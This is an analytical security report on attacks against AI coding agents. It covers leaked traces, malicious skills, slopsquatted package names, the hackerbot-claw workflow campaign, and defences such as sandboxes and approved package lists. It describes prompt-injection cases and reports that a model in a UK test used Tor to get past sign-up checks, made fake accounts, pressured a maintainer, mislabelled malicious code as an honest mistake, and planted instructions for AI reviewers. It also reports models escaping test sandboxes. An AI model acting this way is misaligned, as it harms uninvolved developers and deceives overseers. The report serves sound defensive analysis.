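An agent's trace can include any secret in a file the agent reads or in a command's output. Companies that keep traces for training or debugging need to remove these secrets before sharing the traces. Cursor reports that the traces exposed API credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but a single credential can be enough to give an attacker access to a valuable system.

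*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October, 23 days before the malicious extension appeared. By then, the attacker could already have copied other credentials from the traces, so turning off the key Cursor had given Fireworks wouldn't have been enough, and each of those other credentials needed replacing too.

Cursor took the marketplace offline, checked that the attacker hadn't altered any other extension and rebuilt the system. It has since replaced all the credentials in its internal systems and restricted where many of them can be used. It last saw attacker activity on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

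### Pinning, scanning and publisher checks

Each of these attacks gets past at least one of the usual protections.

| Case | Pinning | Scanning | Publisher checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | No, because the pinned version would already be malicious | Probably for many of the skills, since they used the same trick | Partly, by limiting what new accounts can publish |
| Plugin4Shell | Yes, if the agent checks the hash of what it received | Only a scan of the installed code, since the marketplace reviewed different code | No, if the attacker has taken over an honest owner's repository |
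| Cursor's marketplace | A version number would not help, but a hash of Anthropic's original file would | Only a scan of the copy on the cache | Checking the publisher's account would not help, but checking its signature on the file would |

Scanners work best against bulk campaigns such as ClawHavoc, in which hundreds of skills share one method. Snyk reports that its most serious checks caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and wrongly flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. But Snyk had used its scanner to help find those malicious skills, which inflates the detection rate.

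The second result doesn't rule out many false alarms, because a scanner that correctly passes 100 harmless skills could still wrongly flag 3% of harmless skills in a larger sample. If a scanner with that error rate checked the 98,380 skills in the large study and caught 90% of the 157 malicious ones, it would find 141 of them and wrongly flag about 2,900 harmless skills. Only about one alert in 22 would be correct.

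Attackers can also adapt malicious skills to evade scanners. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), Trail of Bits reports getting malicious skills past ClawHub's detector and four other scanners. The detector described in *SkillScreen* (2026) sends suspicious skills to a person for review, but it reads only the written instructions. Finding malicious behaviour that exists only in a skill's scripts requires a separate analysis of the whole package.

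Stricter rules for publishers could have slowed ClawHavoc, since a single account published 677 of the skills in VPN Central's count. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have forced the attackers to register many more accounts. A minimum account age would help less, since few of the attackers in Nakibly and Babo's study used new accounts.

Neither kind of rule would have stopped the attack on Cursor's marketplace, because the attacker never used a publisher's account. The listing carried Anthropic's name, and the files had the version numbers that users expected. Cursor's editor could have detected the change by checking each download against a signature from Anthropic or a hash of the file on Open VSX. The hash would have to come from outside the cache, since an attacker who can replace the extension there could also replace its hash.

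## Invented package names that attackers can register

A coding agent can install malware if its model gets a package's name wrong. Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, and anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI. Registering such a name and waiting for someone to install the package is called slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Typosquatting, an older trick, relies on people mistyping the name of a real package.

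The attacker asks a model ordinary coding questions, notes which packages in the answers are missing from the registry, and publishes malware under one of those names. Later, a developer gives an agent a similar task. The model produces the same name, the agent installs the package, and its install script runs with the developer's permissions. The attacker never has to contact the victim or plant an instruction.

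An invented package name does little harm until someone registers it, because the install command fails and the agent reads the error and tries something else. Once an attacker registers the name, the command succeeds and the agent no longer gets an error.

### The first large study

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code for *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at USENIX Security in 2025. Half of the coding tasks came from Stack Overflow and the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from install commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages the code and the task required. They compared these names with the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

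The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) were of packages that didn't exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, averaged 5.2% nonexistent packages, compared with 21.7% for the 13 open models.

These rates are out of date because the models tested date from 2023 and 2024. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) still presents the 19.7% rate as current. Even in 2024, the figure applied to a sample of mostly open models, many of them small.

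Few of the invented names looked like typing errors. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and 48.6% were at least six characters away. A filter that looks for misspellings of popular packages would have missed most of them.

### Why repetition matters more than the rate

An attacker can exploit an invented package name only if a model generates it again. To measure how often this happens, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten reruns in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%.

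Suppose an attacker has collected 100 invented names and repeats each prompt ten times, which gives 1,000 answers. At the study's rates:

- 43 names come back every time, for 430 appearances.
- 39 names never come back.
- The other 18 come back between one and nine times each, for 18 to 162 appearances.

The 43 persistent names therefore account for at least 430 of 592 appearances, or 73%. An attacker can find them by repeating each prompt ten times, and can ignore the other names.

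The overall rate of invented package names doesn't show how often a model repeats the same one. If a model invents 5% of its package names but makes up a different one each time, registering any of them is almost useless, whereas if it repeats the same name, one registration can reach everyone who asks the same question. Allowing for chance, a name that appeared in ten answers out of ten might have a true rate as low as 72%, and 720 of every 1,000 people who asked would still see it.

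However, those people would have to use the same wording and the same model. The repeat test covered four models and used identical wording each time a prompt was run, and 81% of the invented names in the full study were each generated by only one model.

### Newer models, and agents that can search

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was in the middle of the group at 4.8%, so the gap between commercial and open models had closed, at least among the strongest.

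Those rates come from a corrected version of November 2026, which lowered the earlier rates by about a fifth. The main error in the earlier versions was counting some correct import names as invented packages, because a Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. The comparison with 2024 is also rough, because Churilov took names only from the models' answers and did not ask for lists of packages.

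All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach customers of four AI companies. Attackers cannot register every invented name. Four of the 104 are in a section of npm owned by the Ember project, and PyPI told Churilov that its rules blocked many of the Python names on an earlier list.

Smaller models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Adding retrieved information to the prompt cut this to 11.5%.

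None of these experiments let an agent look up a name before using it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could, though with GitHub repositories instead of packages. They asked Cursor's command-line agent to download a project by name, so the agent had to work out which account owned it. When the agent searched the web first, it got the address right 93.4% of the time. It skipped the search in about a third of runs, and got the address wrong in 99.1% of those.

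The 99.1% figure doesn't apply to package names, because the projects were mostly too new for the models to know and their owners' names were hard to guess. But the experiment shows that a search tool protects only the agents that use it. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in most runs and made no mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom searched and got 71.5% wrong. When the researchers registered one of the invented accounts and put instructions there, six coding assistants downloaded the project and carried them out in 20% to 65% of trials.

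There is little data from everyday use. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) checked every package his agents tried to install in August 2026. Of 34 names, only one was missing from the registries, and that was a package he had written but never published. One developer's records can't establish a rate, but they suggest that agents doing routine work mostly install packages that exist.

### How react-codeshift spread

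An invented name can also spread through files that people copy. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes a case he found for Aikido Security while searching GitHub for packages that nobody had published. On 17 October 2025, one commit added 47 AI-generated skills to the public repository wshobson/agents. At least two of them included a command to download and run an npm package called react-codeshift.

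No such package existed. Two real tools have similar names, jscodeshift and react-codemod, and Eriksen concludes that a model merged the two names. The explanation fits, though nobody has published the session that produced the skills.

By 14 January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories, none of them a major project. About 100 were forks that kept the file in its original place. One person had copied the file into more than 30 repositories, and someone else had translated it into Japanese. Eriksen traced all 237 to the October commit, so they are copies of one mistake and don't show how often models make it.

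Eriksen registered the name that day and published an empty package. More than 200 repositories already contained the name when he came across it, though DZone wrongly reports that it spread after he registered it.

The package, a harmless empty placeholder, had about 74 downloads on its first day, which is normal for a new package because mirrors and security scanners fetch everything. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. Eriksen attributes these twelve downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, since unused packages usually drop to zero, but npm's count doesn't distinguish an agent from a person who typed the command.

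The original skill has apparently been corrected. A 7 March audit on skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) lists commands for jscodeshift and another real tool instead. Copies of the skill may still contain the old command.

Companies' own documentation can cause the same problem. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed names in llms.txt files on 120 domains. Websites publish these files for AI agents to read. Some of the names may be outdated rather than invented. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), registering one name made a Fortune 500 company's agent contact the researchers' server within an hour.

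### Have attackers used invented names?

At least one malicious package has appeared under a name that models had already invented. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names for about six months and found that 25 of them (1.1%) had been registered. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The attacker may have chosen the name for reasons unrelated to the models, and there is no evidence that an agent installed the package. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of 22 of the other packages, so some of those could also be malicious.

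The other reported cases are weaker.

| Case | Did a model invent the name first? | Was the package malicious? |
|---|---|---|
| One npm name followed by Churilov | Yes | Yes |
| At least 23 other names in Churilov's data | Unknown, because the malware predates the test | Yes, and the registries had removed it |
| unused-imports | Disputed | Yes |
| "Events Channel", named by OpenSourceMalware | Claimed, without published proof | Reported as malicious |
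| Unnamed package at the software company Softjourn | Reported second-hand | Reported second-hand |
| react-codeshift | Probably | No |

Look-alike and hallucinated package names can be hard to tell apart. DZone describes unused-imports as a look-alike, meant to catch developers who want the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports, while Xygeni (2026) calls it hallucinated. Both could be right, since a model may mix up the same names that people do. Of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 differ by one character from the name of a registered package.

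Hijacked packages are a separate problem. The attackers who compromised Nx and TanStack published malware under the real names of trusted projects, so a model that named every package correctly would still have installed it.

Researchers have shown that people will install packages whose names were invented by models. In a test described by Aikido, researcher Bar Lanyado registered huggingface-cli after models had suggested it. His harmless package had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the name appeared in Alibaba's published installation instructions. Attackers may not have to wait for a model to make this mistake, since *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) reports that a malicious skill can induce it.

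### Checking that a package exists

Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, does not protect against a name that an attacker has already registered. The check catches only unregistered names, and installing those would have failed anyway.

It also raises false alarms. Schipper's one missing package was his own, and companies have private packages that no public registry lists.

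In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small open models with 300 prompts, many designed to provoke mistakes. Their detector flagged a name as invented in 179 cases, but in about half of them the name already existed on PyPI. This result probably overstates the problem, because the detector also collected names from import statements. Of the 90 flags on existing packages, 54 were for six names, such as `pil` and `faiss`, that are correct when importing a well-known package. The risk arises when an agent uses the import name to install the package. Schipper found that `tabula` on PyPI is a non-malicious text formatter last updated in 2012. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDFs needs `tabula-py`.

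A more thorough check would also consider where the package comes from and whether its name resembles another. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot's command-line agent had no automatic check of this kind and relied on the model or the user. They built one that runs before each installation. According to *YUL* (2026), it caught 10 of their 11 attack scenarios. Those scenarios involved misspellings, untrusted sources and vulnerable versions, so an invented name that resembles no real package and is registered on PyPI itself would probably get through.

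### Waiting before installing new releases

Another proposal is to refuse any release younger than a set age, such as a week, in the hope that someone else finds the malware first. This works well against hijacked packages. The tampered Cline release was the latest version for about eight hours, and npm removed the malicious versions of the main Nx package after just over four hours.

It would also have helped at Softjourn. Churchill reports that an engineer there was about to install a package his agent had suggested but stopped when he noticed that its repository was only a few days old.

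A patient attacker can wait out the delay, because models will still generate a persistent name months later. When Churilov checked the registries on 7 November, all 25 of the registered names had been taken for at least 38 days, so a one-week wait would no longer have blocked their first releases. If an attacker published a harmless package and added malware later, the new version would face its own wait only if the rule applied to every version and not just to the age of the package.

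The wait also helps only if someone checks the package during it. Monitoring companies can compare a hijacked release with the previous version, which is how StepSecurity noticed that Cline's hijacked release lacked the usual record of origin. A new package has no previous version to compare, and one with a few downloads a day, like react-codeshift, has few users who might report it.

Waiting also delays security fixes, so teams need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones. Letting an agent grant itself an exception removes the protection.

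### Approved lists

An approved list lets an agent install only packages that someone has already accepted, so installing a package with an invented name fails even if an attacker registered it long ago. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective than checking whether a package exists, but call it blunt because somebody has to keep the list up to date.

Popularity is a poor way to decide which packages to trust. Lanyado's package had tens of thousands of downloads. Bagmar and Saraf point to `sklearn`, an obsolete placeholder on PyPI that still gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want scikit-learn.

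If an agent requests a package and the reviewer checks only that it exists and has a convincing description, an attacker's package can get onto the approved list. It is safer for the reviewer to follow a link from the official documentation of the tool the developer wants, because the attacker doesn't control that page.

The list also needs pinned versions or a waiting period, because a company that had approved Nx by name alone could still have received the malicious versions in August 2025.

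## Agents that attack software projects

In two cases from 2026, an AI agent appears to have carried out the attack itself. In February, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent, began attacking public repositories and took over one. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project during a government test, although nobody had asked it to attack the project.

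### Seven projects in ten days

*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report by a co-founder of StepSecurity, describes the first case in the most detail. StepSecurity also spotted the tampered Cline release. The hackerbot-claw account was one day old when the attacks began on 21 February. By 2 March, it had opened at least 12 pull requests and attacked at least seven projects.

The attacker needed no special access to find targets, because anyone can read the workflow files in a public repository. A program can download them in bulk and look for known mistakes, as Wang and colleagues' scanner did. According to its profile, the account used an index of nine classes of flaw, divided into 47 patterns, to pick out weak workflows before testing an attack on them. The attacker then had to start the workflow by opening a pull request or posting a comment that the project's automation treated as a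 command.

In six of the projects, the attacker tried to make the build machine download and run a script from the same server. The workflows ran a stranger's code or pasted a stranger's text into a shell command, mistakes that other projects had made before.

| Project | Where the attacker put the command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of Go software | A script that checks contributions | Ran, and sent out a token with write access |
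| Akri, a cloud project | A script that updates version numbers | Ran |
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | A setup step for the build | Ran, and led to the takeover of the repository |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The name of a branch | Probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | The name of a file | May have run |
| RustPython, a Python interpreter | The name of a branch | Started but failed |
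| Ambient Code's platform | Instructions to Claude in CLAUDE.md | Claude refused |

Sharma gives the number of successful attacks as four, five and six in different places. The build logs confirm that the script ran in three projects. At Microsoft, a step that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, which is long enough to fetch and run a script. The Datadog log has a similar delay but also contains the decoding error that stopped the attack on RustPython, so it is less clear that the attack on Datadog succeeded. Datadog's maintainers fixed their workflows within nine hours. Sharma takes this as a sign that they had confirmed the attack, though a team might hurry just as much after a failed one.

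The attack on awesome-go took six pull requests over 18 hours. The first four failed because of a problem fetching the code, and the last one sent out the job's token. The token gave its holder permission to change code and merge pull requests in a repository with more than 140,000 stars, but Sharma doesn't describe any use of it.

### Damage to Trivy

Many companies run Trivy in their build systems to look for vulnerable software. On 28 February at 03:28 UTC, a pull request to Trivy's repository started a workflow that exposed a personal access token, which carries an account's permissions rather than just those of one job. Nineteen minutes later, someone used the token to push a commit directly to the repository. The commit added a joking message to the README saying its author had revoked the token and the project was now safe.

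According to Sharma's summary of a disclosure by Aqua Security, which owns Trivy, whoever held the token made Trivy's repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. They also deleted every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and pushed a suspicious file to Trivy's editor extension on Open VSX. This could have spread the attack to developers' own computers. Sharma calls the file malicious in one passage but doesn't show what it did.

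Aqua removed the file, revoked the token used to publish it, restored the repository and republished the latest version. It said people who had installed Trivy through container images or package managers should not be affected.

Attackers later compromised Trivy again and also compromised LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. Sharma's account covers events only up to 2 March, so it provides no evidence about whether those attackers used anything stolen in February.

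### A Claude reviewer that refused

Ambient Code's project ran Claude Code on incoming pull requests. The attacker opened one that replaced the 109 lines of CLAUDE.md with instructions to add a line to the README, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request. A second pull request presented similar instructions as the project's review guidelines. The workflow downloaded the attacker's version of the file and had Claude read it as project guidance.

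Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused both times and began each review with a warning to the maintainers. The second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

Sharma calls this the only defence that worked in the campaign. But the workflow also limited Claude to reading issues and pull requests and posting comments, so it could not have committed anything even if it had obeyed. It could still have posted the fake approval, and its refusal prevented that.

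Two refusals by one model don't establish how reliable such refusals are. The attack was also easy to recognise, because the text that the attacker wanted in the README announced a successful prompt injection. The planted file that misled Claude's review in *GitInject* was much less obvious.

### How much of the campaign was automatic

The claim that hackerbot-claw was an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5 comes from its own profile, which also requested cryptocurrency donations. Datadog, one of the targets, writes only that the attacker "claimed" to be an AI agent. Others state its autonomy as fact. Robinson (2026) describes an autonomous campaign in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an Open Source Security Foundation advisory, and Upwind writes in its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* that the attacks needed no human operator.

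Pillar Security found that a scheduled workflow updated the account's profile with text from a private page. The updates were therefore automated, but a person could have written the text.

The attacks are consistent with an agent but don't prove that one was involved. The commands suited each project's workflow, and the six attempts on awesome-go resemble an agent's loop of running something, reading the error and trying again. But people debug the same way, and one person with a few scripts could open a dozen pull requests in ten days. A record of the model's sessions would be much better evidence, but Sharma's account doesn't include one.

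Whatever the model did afterwards, somebody set up the account and server used in the attacks. Upwind thinks this was probably a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. That would fit the message in Trivy's README but not the deletion of years of releases. GitHub has since removed the account, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026).

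### Claude Mythos 5 in a government test

The evidence for the second case is much better because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded what the agent did. The agent had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a small simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of such challenges by seven models. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities. It did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone.

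Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub and searched for a repository that the machine might be downloading software from. It chose one belonging to developers with no connection to the test. It used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's sign-up checks, then opened an account and submitted a pull request containing malicious code.

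A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 posted comments and sent emails to make the change look safe, using fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and pretended to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change.

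Mythos 5 also targeted other people's coding agents. In five of the eight other runs in which it broke the limits, it tried to plant instructions for an AI reviewer that it expected to read its code, according to XenoSpectrum. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them.

UK AISI's security staff noticed the Tor traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no harm to anyone, although some actions had what it calls a limited real-world effect. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the people they had contacted.

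The test conditions explain part of this behaviour. Some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the flag, which may have made the challenge impossible to solve within the rules. But UK AISI writes that agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. The programmer Simon Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and no classifiers. His criticism of the test is fair, but those conditions don't explain why a model asked to solve a puzzle in a simulated network would deceive a stranger.

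UK AISI also points out that the public can't use these models in the configuration it tested. This offers only limited reassurance about Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only to invited organisations doing defensive security work, but gives them a version without the classifiers built into its general-release model, Fable 5.

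### Telling the model that the maintainer was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for UK AISI whether this was an honest mistake. They resumed the run from just before the model submitted its malicious change and used a simulator to answer its commands, so that nothing reached the internet. They also edited the summary that had replaced the earlier part of the conversation, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real.

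Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when the summary included all 16 statements. When the researchers asked it directly about the situation, about four of the statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It could reach the right conclusion when asked, but it kept attacking anyway. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs. This direct ban worked far better than any number of facts, but it still failed too often to be a reliable safeguard.

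When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for answering no. The most common was that the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which it took to mean that the testers had planted the project as a target for prompt injection. It drew the same conclusion from a profile that mentioned AI coding tools or invited contributions. All of these are ordinary in open-source projects. The bad reasons all supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue, and Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

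They then placed eight models in 100 other simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
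| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might deliver one if the attack were easier. The attack rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because its reasoning usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

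### Why newer Claude models attack less

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same nine runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, from August, which focused on how to test capable agents safely. By October, Anthropic was calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not acted as people intended. It ranked the case alongside an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a different security test.

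Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer Claude models attack far less, but they differ on why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the newer models also suspect much more often that their alignment is being tested, and may behave well for that reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The existing experiments can't separate the two explanations, so the newest models' low attack rates are weak evidence of what they would do on a real project when they don't suspect a test.

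### Reviewing contributions from agents

If hackerbot-claw's description of itself was accurate, it did what its operator had built it to do. UK AISI, by contrast, wanted Mythos 5 to get a flag from a simulated network, and the model chose to attack a third party's project to get it. An agent can therefore attack a project that its user doesn't know exists. The two cases call for different precautions, but maintainers usually can't tell which kind of agent they are dealing with.

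Most of hackerbot-claw's attacks did their damage before anyone reviewed the pull request. At RustPython, one of the two submissions added a single blank line, and at Microsoft the change was one character long. The attacker's command was in the branch name, so even a careful review of the code would have found nothing wrong. As with the other workflow flaws, projects have to limit what a stranger can trigger. After the attack, Datadog's maintainers let only members and owners start the affected workflow, and made the tokens in eight workflow files read-only.

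Mythos 5 needed a person to accept its code, and review stopped it. UK AISI warns that in several cases review only narrowly succeeded, and that it depended on human vigilance. Maintainers should give no weight to support from unfamiliar accounts, since one agent can run several of them. After a contributor corrects a suspicious change, the maintainer needs to reread the whole change, not just the correction. An AI reviewer can help, but its approval shouldn't be enough to merge a stranger's code when the author may have written instructions for the AI.

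A rule requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI would have done little in either case. Hackerbot-claw announced that it was an agent, and its attacks still ran. Mythos 5 pretended to be several people. It also kept arguing after the warning, which takes an agent almost no effort but uses up a good deal of a volunteer's time. Once someone has found malicious code in a pull request, the maintainer can close it, report the account to GitHub and ignore any replies.

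## Which defences would have stopped which attack

Attackers reached coding agents by different routes, so a control that would have stopped one attack often does nothing against another. The table compares eleven cases.

| Case | Entry point | Did a model have to act on the attacker's text? | Privileges gained | How it spread | A control that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom demonstration | Setup notes and a DNS record | Yes, but it looked like normal setup | The developer's account | It didn't | A sandbox that can reach only the package registry |
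| Agentjacking | A fake error report | Yes | The developer's account | Through a second agent in one test | A sandbox that allows only known addresses |
| Cline | An issue title | Yes | A weak job, then publishing tokens | Build cache, then npm | No shell for the triage agent |
| Gemini CLI's triage workflow | An issue's text | Yes | The job's API key and GitHub token | It didn't | No secrets in the job |
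| Nx | A pull request title | Only for the file search | Nx's npm token, then victims' accounts | npm, then stolen GitHub tokens | Disabled install scripts on victims' machines |
| Miasma | Project settings files | Only in Cursor | The developer's account | Stolen tokens that could change other repositories | Fresh approval for each new hook or task |
| ClawHavoc | Skills on a marketplace | Yes, unless the user ran the setup step | The user's account | Bulk uploads | Review before publication |
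| Cursor's marketplace | A stolen credential | No | The user's account | Tampered downloads | A signature check on the extension |
| Invented package names | A registered name | No, the model made the mistake itself | The developer's account | Copied skill files | An approved package list |
| hackerbot-claw | Pull requests and branch names | Only at Ambient Code, where Claude refused | Job tokens, and a personal token at Trivy | A search for weak workflows | No privileged jobs that outsiders can start |
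| Claude Mythos 5 | A pull request | No, a maintainer had to accept it | None | Later agents reused its accounts | A test network without open internet access |

Five of the attacks (Axiom, agentjacking, Cline, Gemini CLI's workflow and ClawHavoc) depended mainly on a model acting on the attacker's text. In Axiom and ClawHavoc, that text looked just like guidance the user wanted the agent to follow. A model that recognised every planted instruction would still not have stopped most of the other six attacks.

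### Narrow tool permissions

A framework can limit an agent to the tools its job requires. An agent that labels issues only has to read an issue and return a label, so Cline's maintainers would have lost little by removing their agent's shell access. An agent that fixes bugs has to run the project's code, which makes it much harder to limit to a few tools.

Users also loosen the limits to avoid interruptions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allowed every command, or any code in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same power. Auto mode ignores rules that broad.

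One powerful tool can let an agent get around the limits on its other tools. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration in which the file-reading tool in Google's Antigravity editor was blocked from opening a file of secrets, so the model printed the file with a shell command. In Google's triage workflow, a tool that could publish text was enough to leak the keys.

Tool permissions have no effect on code that runs without a request from the model. Miasma's hooks and the install script in the Nx packages both ran this way.

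### Sandboxes with restricted network access

A sandbox works even if nobody recognises the attack, because the operating system enforces the same limits on every command. Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode* warns that running a task in a temporary folder doesn't give this protection, because a folder's name doesn't restrict what a command can do.

Network rules have to check more than the address, because an attacker may be able to receive data through an approved site. Willison reports two attacks by the security company PromptArmor that got through lists of approved sites. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's servers. The attacker's text included the attacker's Anthropic key, so the agent could upload the victim's files to the attacker's account. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can create an address and read whatever arrives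 there.

GitHub poses the same problem for developers, since a sandbox that allows access to it would have let through both the Nx malware's uploads and Guan's attacks. Limits on file access would have helped against the Nx malware, because a script confined to the project folder can't read tokens elsewhere on the machine.

The large experiments didn't test a strict sandbox, so the argument for sandboxes is based on how the attacks worked. How an attack worked is good evidence when the attack needed a connection that the sandbox forbids.

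Sandboxes have flaws too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a subsequent review, which found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Those agents were taking security tests, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent fixing a bug would escape.

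The main drawback of a sandbox is inconvenience, because builds often need to download things. It also can't stop an agent from writing a misleading code review, and it doesn't cover programs that the user or the editor starts outside it.

### Keeping secrets away from strangers' text

Maintainers can protect valuable secrets by keeping them out of any job that reads text from strangers, as in the safer workflow for labelling issues. In *GitInject*'s tests, keeping GitHub's token off the disk was enough to stop three of nine attacks, without disrupting the agent's ordinary work.

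Cline's triage job already had access to few secrets, but the attacker apparently used the shared build cache to reach the publishing tokens. Maintainers therefore have to separate everything that a privileged job will later load from less privileged jobs.

The separation is harder on a laptop, because developers need their tokens to do their work. Willison suggests giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which reduces the damage from a theft but doesn't prevent it. This would have helped many of Nx's victims, but not with the GitHub tokens that the attacker used in the second wave, because developers need write access to their real repositories. They can still limit how many repositories each token covers.

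### Approval prompts

Anthropic's study of testers found that users seldom refuse even a plainly dangerous command. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. An agent making many edits queues one malicious command, and a tired user clicks "Approve All".

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. Asking users for approval rarely, and only for important decisions, is likely to protect them better than asking about every command.

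An approval prompt also helps only if it gives the user enough information to recognise the danger. Axiom's initialisation command looked harmless, and Miasma's victims saw at most a request to trust a familiar project. The Nx malware bypassed the prompts by starting the agents with approvals turned off.

### Disabled install scripts

Blocking install scripts in the package manager prevents a malicious package from running the attacker's code during installation. This would have stopped the scripts in Cline's triage job, the tampered Cline release and the Nx packages. The setting is now npm's default for dependencies and does not depend on the judgement of a model or a person.

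Some legitimate packages compile code or download a program during installation, so they break until someone allows their install scripts to run. An agent that can grant this permission itself may do so as soon as it sees the error.

Blocking install scripts only delays an attacker whose code is in the package itself, because that code runs when the developer's program loads the package. The Hades malware, for example, could start when a developer ran Python. An attacker also doesn't need an install script if a command downloads and runs the package in one step, like the one for react-codeshift.

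### Filtering hidden text

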